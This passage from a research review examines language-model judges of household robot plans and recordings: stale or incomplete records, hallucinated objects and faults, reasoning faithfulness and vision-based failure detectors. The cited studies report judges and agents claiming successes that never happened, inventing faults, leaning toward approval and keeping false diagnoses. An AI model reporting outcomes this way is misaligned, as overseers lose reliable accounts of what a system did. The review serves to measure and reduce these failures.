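| Judge | No record | Record: "in force" | Record: "no replacement recorded" | Record labelled as an unverified note | Record with a warning that it is incomplete |
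|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with none. The wording "no replacement recorded" is literally true, but it did not help the judges catch the problems they had missed because of the incomplete record. Most of the misses were approvals without comment, so a person reading the output would have seen no sign that the record and the documents disagreed.

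Warning the three larger models that the record was incomplete restored nearly all their catches, but it also brought back their false alarms. Shah and colleagues included 48 correct citations of older standards that a newer document had amended but not replaced. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged none of them with the plain record and 8 with the warning, the same number as with no record. After the warning, the judges seem to have gone back to relying on the documents alone.

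A rough calculation shows how complete a record must be before it helps. If it covers a share c of the changes, and the judge catches a share a of the changes that it covers and b of those that it omits, the overall catch rate is

ca + (1 − c)b

For Gemini 3.1 Pro, a is 1 and b is 1/24. Without a record, the model caught 43 of the 48 outdated citations, so a record raises its catch rate only if the record covers more than about 89% of the replacements. The same calculation gives 93% for GPT-5.5, 66% for Gemma and 63% for Claude. These thresholds are rough because they rest on 24 deletions and the results varied with which replacements were missing. They also ignore the false alarms that a record prevents.

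The thresholds apply only to a judge that has other evidence of the change. A household judge usually has no other evidence of a recall, so even a register that covers only half of all recalls is useful. The register becomes a risk when it conflicts with another source, for instance when a manual contains a new warning but the register shows no recall. Letting the judge report the conflict may help. When Shah and colleagues added that option, Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 omitted replacements, but the other three judges used it for at most three each.

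A gap in a list of robot commands would probably cause the opposite error. If the list omits Descale, a judge that relies on it would reject a valid step. This is an inference, because Shah and colleagues tested only omissions that made an outdated document look current.

Some checks for outdated information do not need a judge. In one experiment, a lookup in the complete record caught every outdated citation with no false alarms. A program can also compare each command in a plan with the robot's current command list, or a machine's model number with a recall register, and it can do this for every plan, whether or not the judge flags it. The judge is more useful when text needs interpretation, for example to decide whether a new warning about steam applies to the step where the robot reaches over the machine.

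These experiments show how judges handle supplied facts, which is only part of the problem. They do not measure the effect of a cutoff. Lee and colleagues used invented answers. Shah and colleagues gave the judge both documents and did not choose replacements based on whether they postdated its training.

### Why the web-search comparison does not test staleness

Andrade and colleagues gave a judge of web agents a search tool, though this may not be a direct test of outside knowledge. The table shows their results for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

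| Set-up | Accuracy | Successes recognised | Failures recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain judge | 65% | 90% | 47% |
| Plain judge with web search | 64% | 92% | 44% |
| Judge with self-generated criteria | 76% | 84% | 71% |
| Self-generated criteria, written with web search | 74% | 84% | 65% |
| Plain judge, thinking on | 69% | 90% | 55% |
| Plain judge with web search, thinking on | 66% | 73% | 61% |

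Search made little difference to the plain judge. When thinking was switched on, search increased the share of failures the judge recognised by 6 points but reduced the share of successes it recognised by 17. Criteria that the model wrote from its own knowledge helped far more, and using search to write them did not improve the results.

Andrade and colleagues studied agreement bias, and their tasks suited that purpose. The websites were imitations that ran on the researchers' own computers, so a public search engine could not find the prices and products that decided success. In the deodorant task, for example, the judge already had the knowledge it needed, that finding the cheapest product means comparing prices, and only had to apply it.

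Criteria that a model generates itself cannot include a fact it never learned. A judge that describes how people usually make coffee would still include switching on the recalled machine, and might then approve that step with more confidence because it matches the description. Search could well do better than self-generated criteria on such a plan, the reverse of their ranking in the table.

### A time-split experiment

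A direct test would compare a judge's verdicts on plans whose validity depends on facts from before its cutoff with its verdicts on plans that depend on later facts. Both sets should involve the same kinds of changes, such as appliance recalls, revised safety rules and new commands in a published robot manual. The later changes should date from after the model's release, because its training data may include material from after the stated cutoff. The earlier ones should date from well before the stated cutoff, because the model's effective knowledge can end sooner.

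Each change would provide two versions of a plan, one dated before the change and one dated after it. For a recall, both versions include switching on the same machine, which was acceptable only before the recall. For a new command, the plan is invalid before the update and valid afterwards. Shah and colleagues used dates in this way, and in a pilot they found a model that flagged almost every old citation whatever its date. Without the dated pairs, a judge that objected to every coffee machine would seem to know the recalls very well. For the same reason, a rejection should count as catching a recall only if the judge names the recall.

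The prompt would describe the kitchen's layout and the position of every object, so that only knowledge of the change varied. It would also include the date, because without it even a well-informed judge could not apply the facts correctly.

Newer appliances may be harder to judge for other reasons, such as unfamiliar names. Researchers therefore also need comparison plans with equally new appliances and an ordinary fault, such as a missing PickUp. The false acceptance rates below are invented to show the calculation.

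| Type of faulty plan | Before the cutoff | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a recalled appliance | 20% | 60% |
| Contains an ordinary fault | 18% | 23% |

False acceptances rise by 40 points for recalls and by 5 for ordinary faults, so the estimated effect of staleness is 35 points. With 100 independent plans in each cell, the standard error of that estimate is about 8.5 points. An effect of 35 points would be easy to detect, but one of 10 points would need nearly 300 plans per cell just to reach conventional significance. For new commands, the same calculation would use false rejections of valid plans.

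A high error rate on old recalls would need an explanation other than the cutoff. Many recalls receive little publicity, so a model may never have learned about them even if they happened long before its cutoff. The researchers could check this by asking the judge directly whether the manufacturer recalled each appliance. If it answers incorrectly for the old recalls, the cause is that they appear too rarely in the training data, and a later cutoff would not fix the problem.

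A second model, trained after the later changes, could judge the same plans as a further check. If outdated knowledge causes the first model's errors, the newer model should improve mainly on plans that involve the later changes, and much less on those that involve older ones. A model that is better in general would improve on both.

The experiment could also test retrieval by giving the original judge the correct notice, an irrelevant notice of the same length, or a register that omits the change. If the correct notice removes the errors, the judge lacked only the fact. If the errors persist, the judge is failing to use the information it was given, and updating the document store would not fix the problem.

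## Objects, states and faults that a judge invents

A judge that lacks a fact can admit it, guess, or hallucinate. Some hallucinations contradict the judge's input. If the robot picks up the mug at step 1 of the plan and the judge writes that its hand is empty at step 2, anyone can see the error from the text. Others add to the input. If the judge writes that the mug is in the sink and the text does not say where it is, someone would have to look in the kitchen to check. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) uses the common names for the two kinds, intrinsic and extrinsic, and points out that only the intrinsic kind can be checked mechanically against the source.

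The table gives hypothetical examples of what a judge might invent about the coffee plan.

| What the judge invents | Example | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| An object | It passes a step that loads the dishwasher, but the scene description lists no dishwasher | False acceptance of the step |
| A state | It says the hand still holds the mug after step 2, so the pickup at step 4 is redundant | False rejection of the step |
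| A precondition | It says the machine's lid must be open before ToggleOn, and asks for an Open action | False rejection of the plan |
| A fault | It says the agent pours the coffee away, but the plan contains no Pour | False rejection of the plan |
| A success | It says the mug is full, but the plan never switches the machine on | False acceptance of the plan |

Sometimes a false statement in a judge's commentary comes from the input. *HalluPeer* (2026), a benchmark for detecting hallucinations in reviews of scientific papers, describes a manual check of 200 passages that a detector had flagged in human-written reviews. Some were false alarms, because the reviewer had only quoted an exaggerated claim from the paper. A judge may likewise repeat a wrong entry from a state record, in which case the record needs fixing.

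Bias is a consistent lean across many verdicts, so a single hallucinated statement is not enough to show it. A judge that invents successes far more often than faults is both hallucinating and biased. But a judge can be biased without saying anything false, for instance by regularly calling poor plans good enough.

If the text does not mention dirt, a judge can reasonably guess that a mug is probably clean, but stating that the mug is clean with nothing to support it is a hallucination. A planner may treat both statements the same way, but the distinction helps identify the remedy. More information about the mug would replace the guess, whereas a judge that contradicts its input already had the information it needed.

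### One plate or two

Hariharan and colleagues give an example in which the judge flags a valid step. The goal is to set a dinner table, and the actions are:

1. PickUp(Plate)
2. Place(DiningTable)
3. PickUp(Plate)
4. Place(DiningTable)

The judge tagged step 3 for removal. The annotator marked this as an error, because step 4 places a second plate.

The list names objects only by type, so it could describe two events. The agent may have fetched another plate, or it may have lifted the first plate off the table and put it back. In the second case, steps 3 and 4 are redundant. Two plates are more likely given the goal, since people rarely set a dinner table for one, but the goal doesn't specify the number of diners. The annotator may have known about the second plate from the recorded session or inferred it from the goal, as the judge could have done.

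The right label depends on the judge's reason, but the published example shows only the tag. If the judge wrote that the agent picks up the plate it has just put down, it made an extrinsic hallucination, because that claim is not in the text. If it wrote that the step looks like a repetition, it made a rather poor guess, given the goal.

The tag also contains an error that a reader can find from the text alone. The agent needs both step 3 and step 4 if there are two plates, and neither if there is only one. Removing only step 3 is wrong in either case, because it leaves step 4 with nothing to place.

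Object identifiers would remove the ambiguity about the plates. If step 3 read PickUp(Plate_2), a claim that the agent was handling the same plate again would contradict the input, and a program could detect the contradiction by comparing two names. Identifiers would not show how many plates the table needs.

Hariharan and colleagues also gave the judge no tag for an unclear plan. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), models criticise answers to questions, and a critic can also object that the question itself is underspecified. The critic has to support this objection, for example by giving two incompatible interpretations of the question. A judge of the dinner plan could do this easily, and the person who set the goal could then say which interpretation is right.

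### What an invented fault does to later rounds

Suppose the planner accepts the tag and deletes step 3. The plan is now PickUp(Plate), Place(DiningTable), Place(DiningTable), and the last action fails because the hand is empty. The outcome then depends on the judge's second reading. Hariharan and colleagues do not report how this case continued, so the following outcomes are hypothetical.

| Judge's second reading | Planner's response | Result |
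|---|---|---|
| Notices the empty hand and asks for a pickup | Puts step 3 back | The original plan returns, and the judge may tag step 3 again |
| Calls the last Place redundant | Deletes it | The plan runs, but the table has one plate |
| Raises no objection | Changes nothing | The loop ends with a plan that fails at its third action |

In the second case, the judge would probably approve the plan in round three, because every action works and nothing in the list indicates that there was another plate. The judge receives only the goal and the current plan in each round, so it cannot notice what an earlier round removed. Showing it the original plan as well might help. Both the second and the third outcomes would count as convergence.

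Experiments on text have measured how often such damage occurs. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solve 100 olympiad mathematics problems, of which it got 52 right. A reviewer then accepted or rejected each solution, and the solver revised the rejected ones once. When Gemini reviewed its own solutions, it rejected 18 of the 52 correct ones. In revision, it changed three of those 18 answers to wrong ones and kept the other 15.

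A robot's planner may offer less protection against a judge's false objections than the solver in Tanveer's experiment, which did not obey all of them. Hariharan and colleagues define their planner as one that applies the judge's criticisms deterministically and cannot reject them. In Tanveer's experiment, self-review repaired nine wrong answers but also objected to 18 correct ones, and the score rose from 52 to 58. If the solver had obeyed every false objection and ruined all 18 correct answers, the score would have fallen to 43. A reviewer from another model family, gpt-oss-20b, rejected only one correct answer and raised the score to 64. Both reviewers saw only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, so some of their objections may have concerned steps that were present but out of view.

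Masimov and colleagues studied invented faults in a system that repeatedly checks and rewrites answers. GPT-5.4 answered questions about heart disease, GPT-4.1-mini checked each claim against passages from clinical guidelines, and GPT-5.4 rewrote the refuted claims, up to three times. People then audited all 606 first-round refutations. They found that 284 concerned real contradictions of the guidelines, while 235 concerned claims that were consistent with the guidelines. The rest involved other sources or other versions of a guideline.

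The checker had accepted about 14,300 claims, so it wrongly refuted fewer than 2% of the correct ones. Because errors were rare, these false rejections still made up 39% of its objections. Similarly, if household plans contained few errors, a large share of a judge's objections would be false even if it rarely rejected correct steps.

The checker mistakenly refuted 75 distinct claims a total of 235 times. Rewriting turned 15 of these claims into errors and weakened another 17 until the checker stopped refuting them. Between 85% and 95% of the loops converged, depending on how the system retrieved evidence. But among the claims that the checker still refuted in the final answers, 49 were genuine errors, and rewriting had introduced 17 of them.

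Masimov and colleagues conclude that the loop cut hallucinated content roughly tenfold, but that figure includes only errors the checker flagged. A doctor's blind review of 100 accepted claims suggests that the checker missed about 450 other errors (95% interval 95 to 963), compared with the 284 it caught.

A judge that correctly objects to a plan may still propose a wrong repair. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that, in every set-up with enough cases to measure, models that rightly rejected an earlier answer gave another wrong one more than half the time.

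Invented faults are less common in some settings. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) studied ten agents that work through a computer's command line. When their checks signalled an error, there was one about 93% of the time. Their main weakness was missing errors, as nearly four in ten faulty solutions escaped detection. These agents may raise few false alarms because they can run commands to test their work, which a judge that reads only a list of actions cannot do.

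### Agents that invent objects and successes

The best measurements of invented objects in household settings come from tests of models that write goals for a robot. In *HEAL*, Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) gave models a household task and a text description of a scene that deliberately did not match it. The models had to translate the task into a formal goal, such as "book on shelf", for a planning program to use. The test contained 2,574 prompts from the simulators VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR.

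The table shows what share of the objects that a model mentioned did not exist in the VirtualHome scene.

| Model | Unchanged prompt | Task mentions an absent object | One needed object removed | Objects renamed with synonyms | All needed objects absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.2% | 3.0% | 6.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1% | 2.2% | 16.6% | 31.0% | 14.4% |
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 2.9% | 7.6% | 22.6% | 36.8% |
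| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no thinking | 1.3% | 2.1% | 14.4% | 12.7% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 0.5% | 0.6% | 22.4% | 5.7% | 36.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.5% | 12.8% | 22.8% | 8.0% | 37.6% |

The models rarely invented objects when task and scene agreed. When every needed object was absent, the right response was an empty goal, but most of the models often wrote a goal for the missing objects. Gemini 2.5 Flash did this about twice as often with thinking as without. The synonym column measures a milder fault, in which a model uses the wrong name for a real object, such as "bucket" when the scene lists a "pail". A robot that looks up names exactly would still fail.

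Object identifiers did not stop one model from inventing an object. When a task warned the robot not to bump into a printer and the scene had none, the model wrote a goal about "printer.n.01_1", an identifier in the right format. Numbering the plates would therefore help a judge only if someone also checked the judge's identifiers against the scene.

Chakraborty and colleagues also gave three smaller models feedback on their answers. When all the objects a task needed were absent, Gemma 2 9B's rate of inventing objects fell only from 52.6% to 38.2%, even with feedback that named the invented objects. Models that invented nothing could still choose a goal that made little sense. Asked to turn on a washing machine in a bathroom that had none, one model chose to turn on the shower.

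These rates describe models that produce goals, so they cannot serve as error rates for a judge, which has a different task and is usually told to look for faults. However, a judge with a scene description can face the same mismatch. If the plan switches on a washing machine that the scene lacks, the judge may assume the machine exists because the plan mentions it. Researchers could test this by giving a judge HEAL's altered scenes together with plans that use the missing objects. The judges in the TEACh experiment received no scene description, so this mismatch could not arise there.

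In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied software agents, mostly on websites, in office programs and in code repositories. They sort hallucinated actions by whether they contradict the task instructions, the history of the run or the current observation. They count only some wrong actions as hallucinated, because an agent can also fail through bad planning or ignorance of the software.

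To make hallucinations reproducible, Zhang and colleagues ran agents on existing benchmarks and looked for moments that tended to trigger them. They saved everything the agent had received up to each of these moments as a snapshot, then asked each model for the next action. The language model o4-mini also wrote variations on some snapshots. In one snapshot, an agent has to send two people separate messages about their passwords. It tries to open the second person's chat but fails, and the screen still shows the first person's chat. The agent assumes that the switch worked and sends the second person's message to the first person.

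Excluding two DeepSeek models that could not process some of the longest snapshots, models hallucinated in 29–44% of cases. The rate was 41–65% when the task was impossible and 21–56% when an earlier action had not worked as expected. Pop-up windows caused hallucinations in at most 15% of cases. We can infer little about everyday use from these rates, because the researchers selected moments when agents tend to go wrong.

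The password example resembles a judge inventing a success. A monitor that infers from Place(CoffeeMachine) that the mug is in the machine makes the same assumption, and it will be wrong whenever the gripper has dropped the mug. No one has measured whether judges do this as often as agents do.

MIRAGE-Bench measures judges directly. It used o4-mini to decide which actions counted as hallucinations, and on a sample of 160 actions, o4-mini agreed with human annotators 75.6% of the time. On hallucinated actions its accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 80.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 89.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The judge also had information that a plan judge usually lacks, since its prompt described the type of risk to look for and it could read the agent's reasoning. Because the judge disagreed with people on about a quarter of cases, a gap of a few points between two agents in the benchmark means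 little.

*Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) comes closer to judging in a household setting. Its agents acted in ALFWorld and, after each failure, wrote a diagnosis to use in the next attempt. In 16 environments where the agents got stuck, none of their 121 diagnoses named the correct target object. The agents kept acting on these false diagnoses even though the environment restated the correct task each time. When a program instead extracted signs of failure from the log, 86% of diagnoses named the right object, but the agents solved only three of the 16 environments. Dixit and colleagues picked these environments because the agents repeated themselves there, so the study shows that invented diagnoses can persist, but not how common they are.

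### Whether the judge's reasons reveal the error

A judge's written reason can expose a hallucination. If the judge explains that the agent "picks up the same plate again", a reader who knows there was a second plate will see the mistake, but other readers may find the explanation convincing. The judges in Andrade and colleagues' study wrote fluent justifications for failed runs, and GPT-4 often rejected a bad plan for a fault the plan did not have.

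In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested whether a judge's reasons depend on the evidence. Five small open models compared pairs of summaries, most of which were paraphrases of each other. The researchers first mislabelled who had written each summary, then revealed the true sources. Ordinary judges changed their verdicts in 76–85% of cases, although the summaries stayed the same.

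Tapwal and colleagues propose a remedy in which the judge first writes notes with quotations, then scores from those notes without being able to edit them. Judges that followed this procedure changed their verdicts in only 5–22% of cases. They also called more pairs a tie, which leaves less reason to revise and may explain part of the improvement.

The paper also reports that explanations changed greatly even when the verdict did not, but the figures behind this claim are doubtful. Under the paper's own formula, its difference scores of 0.75 to 0.81 would mean that two explanations of the same verdict were less alike than two unrelated texts.

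Requiring judges to quote the plan might work well. If a judge had to quote the line showing that both pickups involve the same plate, it would find no such line. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* similarly requires critics to support each claim with a "witness", such as a counterexample or a violated constraint, that a verifier can check. For a household plan, the witness could be the number of the failing step and the missing precondition.

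Several papers from 2026 score a judge's reasons separately from its verdict. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) uses a second model to check whether a critique supports its own verdict. This would not catch an invented fault, because a false claim that "the agent pours the coffee away" still supports rejecting the plan. *Judging the Justification* (2026) also scores whether the reasons are sound and whether they cover the decisive point. In one of its examples, two explanations correctly prefer the same answer, but one identifies the rival answer's conversion error while the other calls the rival's wrong result factually correct. The two explanations score nearly the same on support for the verdict, and only the scores for soundness and coverage separate them.

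Judges seem most likely to reach correct verdicts for flawed reasons when there are few possible verdicts. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) often found flawed reasons behind correct answers when models chose the better of two responses, but very rarely when they solved mathematics problems, where a wrong method seldom leads to the right answer. A judge that can only keep or remove a step in a household robot's plan also has a good chance of being right for the wrong reason. Training that rewards only correct verdicts may make this worse. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) gives cases in which a judge's reasons deteriorated under such training.

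The reason a judge gives for a fault matters most when another model has to act on it. *BenchTrace* (2026) asked agents to detect an earlier failure, find the step responsible and diagnose the cause. They were better at avoiding the failure afterwards only if they got all three right. Finding the step but not the correct cause was associated with worse results.

A judge can also reach a wrong verdict from true reasons. A judge of the dinner plan could write that the agent has already placed a plate, that step 3 picks up a plate, and that the goal does not ask for two. All three statements are true and would pass a check for hallucinations, but the judge could still conclude that step 3 is redundant, and dropping it would leave the table one plate short.

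## Judges that watch the robot through a camera

A vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text, can use a photograph to check some facts that a judge of written plans has to guess, such as whether the dinner table holds one plate or two. A picture from before the run can help reveal planning failures, and later pictures can reveal execution failures.

| Fault in the coffee task | Kind of failure | What a picture adds |
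|---|---|---|
| The plan never switches the machine on | Planning | Nothing, since the written plan already reveals the fault |
| The plan ignores that the mug is dirty | Planning | The dirt, if it faces the camera |
| The gripper closes beside the mug | Execution | An empty gripper and a mug still on the counter |
| The mug stands slightly out of place in the machine | Execution | A gap of a few pixels, or nothing if the arm blocks the view |

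A model can also misread the pictures it is given. *Grounded Vision-Language Interpreter for Long-Horizon Bimanual Task and Motion Planning* (2025) uses a vision-language model to describe a scene to a formal planning program. Among the failures it lists, the model reported objects that were not there and mistook an apple for a tomato. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) also reads the state of the scene from images and plans with a formal model. It guarantees that every plan can run, but this holds in the simulator only if the formal model is sound and the system has identified the objects correctly.

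### How often judges misread a finished attempt

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) contains 2,197 recorded attempts by robot arms from 14 public sources, 12 with real robots and two simulated. Each judge received the robot's instruction and the recording, and had to say whether the attempt had succeeded. The correct answers were the labels that came with each source. The researchers inspected about a quarter of the clips and replaced any whose label looked wrong or ambiguous. Three quarters of the failures occurred naturally, whereas most such benchmarks stage their failures or create them by editing successful runs.

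The benchmark covers only execution failures. It does not test whether a judge can recognise a bad plan, which Navasardyan and colleagues consider a related problem that needs a separate benchmark.

The 13 judges are six general-purpose vision-language models, two models trained for robotics and five trained to detect robot failures. Their score is balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures. A judge that approves every attempt therefore scores 0.5, the same as guessing, however often the robot succeeds. The overall score is the average over 13 of the 14 sources, because the other source contains only failures. The table shows seven of the judges.

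| Judge | Trained for | Overall | Range across sources | Contact-rich assembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | General use | 0.77 | 0.60–0.90 | 0.60 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | General use | 0.75 | 0.58–0.95 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | General use | 0.69 | 0.49–0.90 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o | General use | 0.69 | 0.54–0.85 | 0.54 |
| Guardian | Failure detection | 0.63 | 0.50–0.85 | 0.53 |
| RoboReward-8B | Failure detection | 0.62 | 0.48–0.82 | 0.50 |
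| Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 | Robotics | 0.61 | 0.49–0.75 | 0.49 |

Even the best judge gave about one wrong verdict in four. On the assembly clips, where an arm fits parts into a task board and removes them, judges were wrong more than a third of the time in every run. None scored above 0.60 in this comparison. When the researchers reran Gemma for another experiment, it scored 0.61 on the same clips, and 0.65 with everything but the relevant region blacked out. These differences may be chance, because with only 124 clips a score near 0.60 has a standard error of about 0.04.

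Navasardyan and colleagues attribute the pattern to the kind of evidence a verdict needs. A judge usually notices when the robot has moved the wrong object, but it often misses a peg that stops just short of its hole or a gripper that closes on nothing. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on the clips the researchers happened to examine, since they did not sort the whole benchmark by type of evidence. They also suggest that the judges may lack knowledge of the task board. Testing people on the same clips would show how much of the problem comes from the video itself, but the paper includes no such test. Four of the sources also recorded force or sound, which the judges did not receive.

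### Which way the judges lean

In their abstract, Navasardyan and colleagues describe "a systematic bias toward predicting success under ambiguous evidence", which resembles the agreement bias of judges that assess software agents. They inferred this from reading a small share of the errors, mostly by Gemma, without a fixed protocol, and they caution that nothing in this part of the paper is a statistically supported claim.

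In one recording, the arm drops an apple on the way to a bowl, and the bowl stays empty until the end. Gemma wrote that the apple was clearly visible inside the bowl. Gemma also approved an attempt in which some grapes appear to be between the gripper's jaws from one camera, while two other cameras show them still on the table.

A rough check is possible because the paper reports how far each pair of judges made the same errors. RoboFAC-7B, one of the specialised judges, calls almost every attempt a failure, so its errors consist of nearly all the 1,021 successes. A judge whose errors overlap heavily with RoboFAC's must have rejected many successes. The overlap, which is the number of shared errors divided by the number of attempts that at least one of the two got wrong, is 0.28 for Gemma and 0.11 for Gemini 3 Flash. With all attempts pooled, their balanced accuracies are 0.76 and 0.74. Together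 these figures imply approximately the following error rates:

| Judge | Failures passed | Successes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 37% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 16% | 32% |

Gemini therefore seems to lean toward judging attempts successful. If half of a robot's attempts succeeded, about 30% of those that Gemini approved would be failures. But Gemma, the model whose reasoning the researchers read, seems to lean toward judging attempts failures. The two models' overlaps with HY-Embodied-0.5, which appears to approve almost everything, also suggest these leanings. Gemma may still give the robot the benefit of the doubt when a picture is ambiguous and reject successes for other reasons. However, the reasoning behind missed failures will show leniency however the model judges the other clips.

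Gemma also wrote longer reasoning when it was wrong, averaging 1,868 characters compared with 1,464 when it was right. Navasardyan and colleagues conclude that more reasoning effort does not reduce the bias. This does not follow from the lengths alone, because a difficult clip could cause both longer reasoning and a wrong verdict. A better test would give the same model the same clips with different limits on its reasoning.

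### Cropping the picture

Cameras usually film the whole workspace, so the detail that shows the outcome may fill only a few dozen pixels. The researchers therefore gave Gemini 3 Flash four frames and the instruction, and asked it to draw a rectangle around the region that would show the outcome. A program cropped the recording to that rectangle, and Gemini judged the cropped version. Footage from wrist cameras and other moving cameras was not cropped.

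Cropping raised balanced accuracy from 0.773 to 0.797, a gain reported as 2.4 percentage points in the abstract and 2.3 in the text. It corrected 223 verdicts and made 160 correct ones wrong, a larger difference than chance would readily explain. The effect varied by source, from a gain of 10.7 points on one simulated set to a loss of 4.5 on a set where a real arm moves items between bins. On assembly, the score rose only from 0.57 to 0.59, so a closer view of the contact helped Gemini judge it only slightly better.

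Combining judges did not help much with assembly either. A majority vote of the three strongest models scored 0.78 overall, compared with 0.76 for the best model alone, but only 0.55 on the assembly clips.

### Separate scores for plans and executions

*Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) trains a judge to check plans before the run and individual steps after the robot has carried them out. To check a plan, the judge receives the instruction, the proposed steps and a picture of the starting scene. To check a step, it receives the task, a description of the step, and pictures taken before and after the step.

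Since recordings of failures are scarce, Pacaud and colleagues made their own from successful runs. For planning failures, a language model replaced an object, a location or a target state in a correct plan, or a program swapped, deleted or inserted steps. For execution failures in simulation, they altered the robot's movements so that, for example, the gripper reached the object but did not close. They could not alter the movements in recordings of real robots, so they changed the instruction to something the robot had not done, or replaced the final picture with the first one so that nothing seemed to have happened. They then fine-tuned (further trained) InternVL3-8B, an open vision-language model, on the resulting collection of over 36,000 examples.

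The next table gives plain accuracy on three collections of real-world recordings that Guardian had not trained on.

| Collection | Guardian: execution | Guardian: planning | GPT-4o: execution | GPT-4o: planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboFail | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| UR5-Fail | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| RoboVQA | 0.85 | – | 0.79 | – |

Navasardyan and colleagues argue that published scores usually pool planning and execution errors, and that this "averages a nearly solved task with an unsolved one". They cite the Guardian paper as one that reports the two separately, but its results do not support that description. Averaged over all the paper's test sets, Guardian's accuracy is 0.83 on execution and 0.84 on planning, which means it misjudges about one plan in six. Planning is easier than execution on UR5-Fail and harder on RoboFail, although RoboFail contains only 30 plans,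 too few for a reliable comparison.

Separate scores are still useful because the two kinds of failure need different fixes. But scores from different papers are comparable only if the papers classify failures in the same way. *Robobench* (2025), the other benchmark that Navasardyan and colleagues cite here, counts missing steps in a plan as "execution errors".

Guardian's errors on plans show where a picture may matter. It passed 15% of the faulty plans and rejected 8% of the correct ones. It caught every contradictory plan, 88% of plans with steps in the wrong order and 86% of plans with a missing step. A judge can often find these faults in the text. Guardian caught only 63% of plans that named the wrong object, a fault that a judge may need to see the scene to notice. Pacaud and colleagues do not report how Guardian does without the picture, so the camera's contribution to plan checking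 is unmeasured. They also made the faulty plans by editing correct ones, and a capable planner's mistakes might be harder to notice.

Guardian passed 24% of failed executions and rejected 9% of successful ones. It was weakest when the robot handled the right object but left it in the wrong place or state, catching 61% of those failures.

An annotator also read Guardian's reasoning on 300 examples. In 68% to 93% of the wrong verdicts, depending on the collection, the first error was in Guardian's description of the pictures and not in what it concluded from them. A judge that misdescribes the scene can reason correctly and still approve a failed grasp.

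### What checking did for the robot

Pacaud and colleagues then connected Guardian to a robot system that plans with a language model. Guardian checked the plan and each completed step, and the system could retry up to three times if Guardian flagged a problem. On ten simulated tasks, the average success rate rose from 0.45 without a judge to 0.54 with Guardian. Guardian's base model, without fine-tuning, raised it to 0.49.

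They also ran three tasks on a real robot arm, with food, fruit and cups. In half the runs, a person interfered by moving an object or swapping it for the wrong one. The table gives the total successes across the three tasks.

| Judge | Normal conditions | With interference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 of 60 | 9 of 60 |
| Base model, not fine-tuned | 28 of 60 | 25 of 60 |
| Guardian | 44 of 60 | 38 of 60 |

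In normal conditions, the robot succeeded 28 times with the untuned judge and 34 times with no judge. Pacaud and colleagues attribute this to the model's poor ability to tell success from failure. If the judge wrongly rejects a success, the robot redoes something that had already worked, and the second attempt may fail. The robot did worse with the untuned judge on all three tasks, but only by one to three runs each, and the total drop is only about one standard error.

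With interference, even the untuned judge nearly tripled the number of successes. A robot that never checks its work will not go back for an object that someone has moved, so almost any judge that prompts a retry might help. The experiment did not include a robot that retried at random, so it cannot separate the benefit of accurate verdicts from the benefit of extra attempts. The paper also does not report how much of the gain came from checking plans and how much from checking executions.

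### Whether fine-tuning carries over to other robots

Guardian's results suggest that fine-tuning can make judges more reliable. But on the wider set of recordings that Navasardyan and colleagues collected, all five specialised judges scored below the models they were fine-tuned from, some slightly and others clearly.

| Specialised judge | Its score | Base model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Guardian | 0.627 | 0.629 |
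| RoboReward-8B | 0.619 | 0.675 |
| ViFailback-8B | 0.587 | 0.675 |
| RoboFAC-7B | 0.514 | 0.555 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | 0.503 | 0.506 |

Guardian and FailSense score almost the same as their base models. But Guardian's average includes two sets of recordings from its own developers, where it beat its base model by 16 and 29 points. On the other eleven sets, it scored 0.596 and the base model scored 0.639. These tests cover only executions, so fine-tuning could still have made Guardian a better judge of plans.

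A judge can score well on an unbalanced test even if it can barely tell success from failure, as RoboFAC-7B shows. Its developers reported an accuracy of 80.6% on a test set in which 79.7% of the attempts were failures, so always answering "failure" would have scored almost as well. On a balanced sample from the same source, RoboFAC-7B recognised all 30 failures but only two of the 30 successes.

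In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) tried to fine-tune a judge without losing the base model's abilities. The judge, RoboJev-27B, was trained on 52,598 recordings, and for some of them the training also penalised verdicts that differed from the base model's. It receives ten frames from the main camera and the last frame from any others, and estimates the probability that the attempt succeeded.

Chen reports balanced accuracy and AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counted as half. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Unlike balanced accuracy, AUROC does not depend on the score threshold for approval.

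| Judge | Frames from main camera | Same robot model: balanced accuracy | Unseen labs and robots: balanced accuracy | Unseen labs and robots: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJev-27B | 10 | 95.2% | 78.2% | 0.890 |
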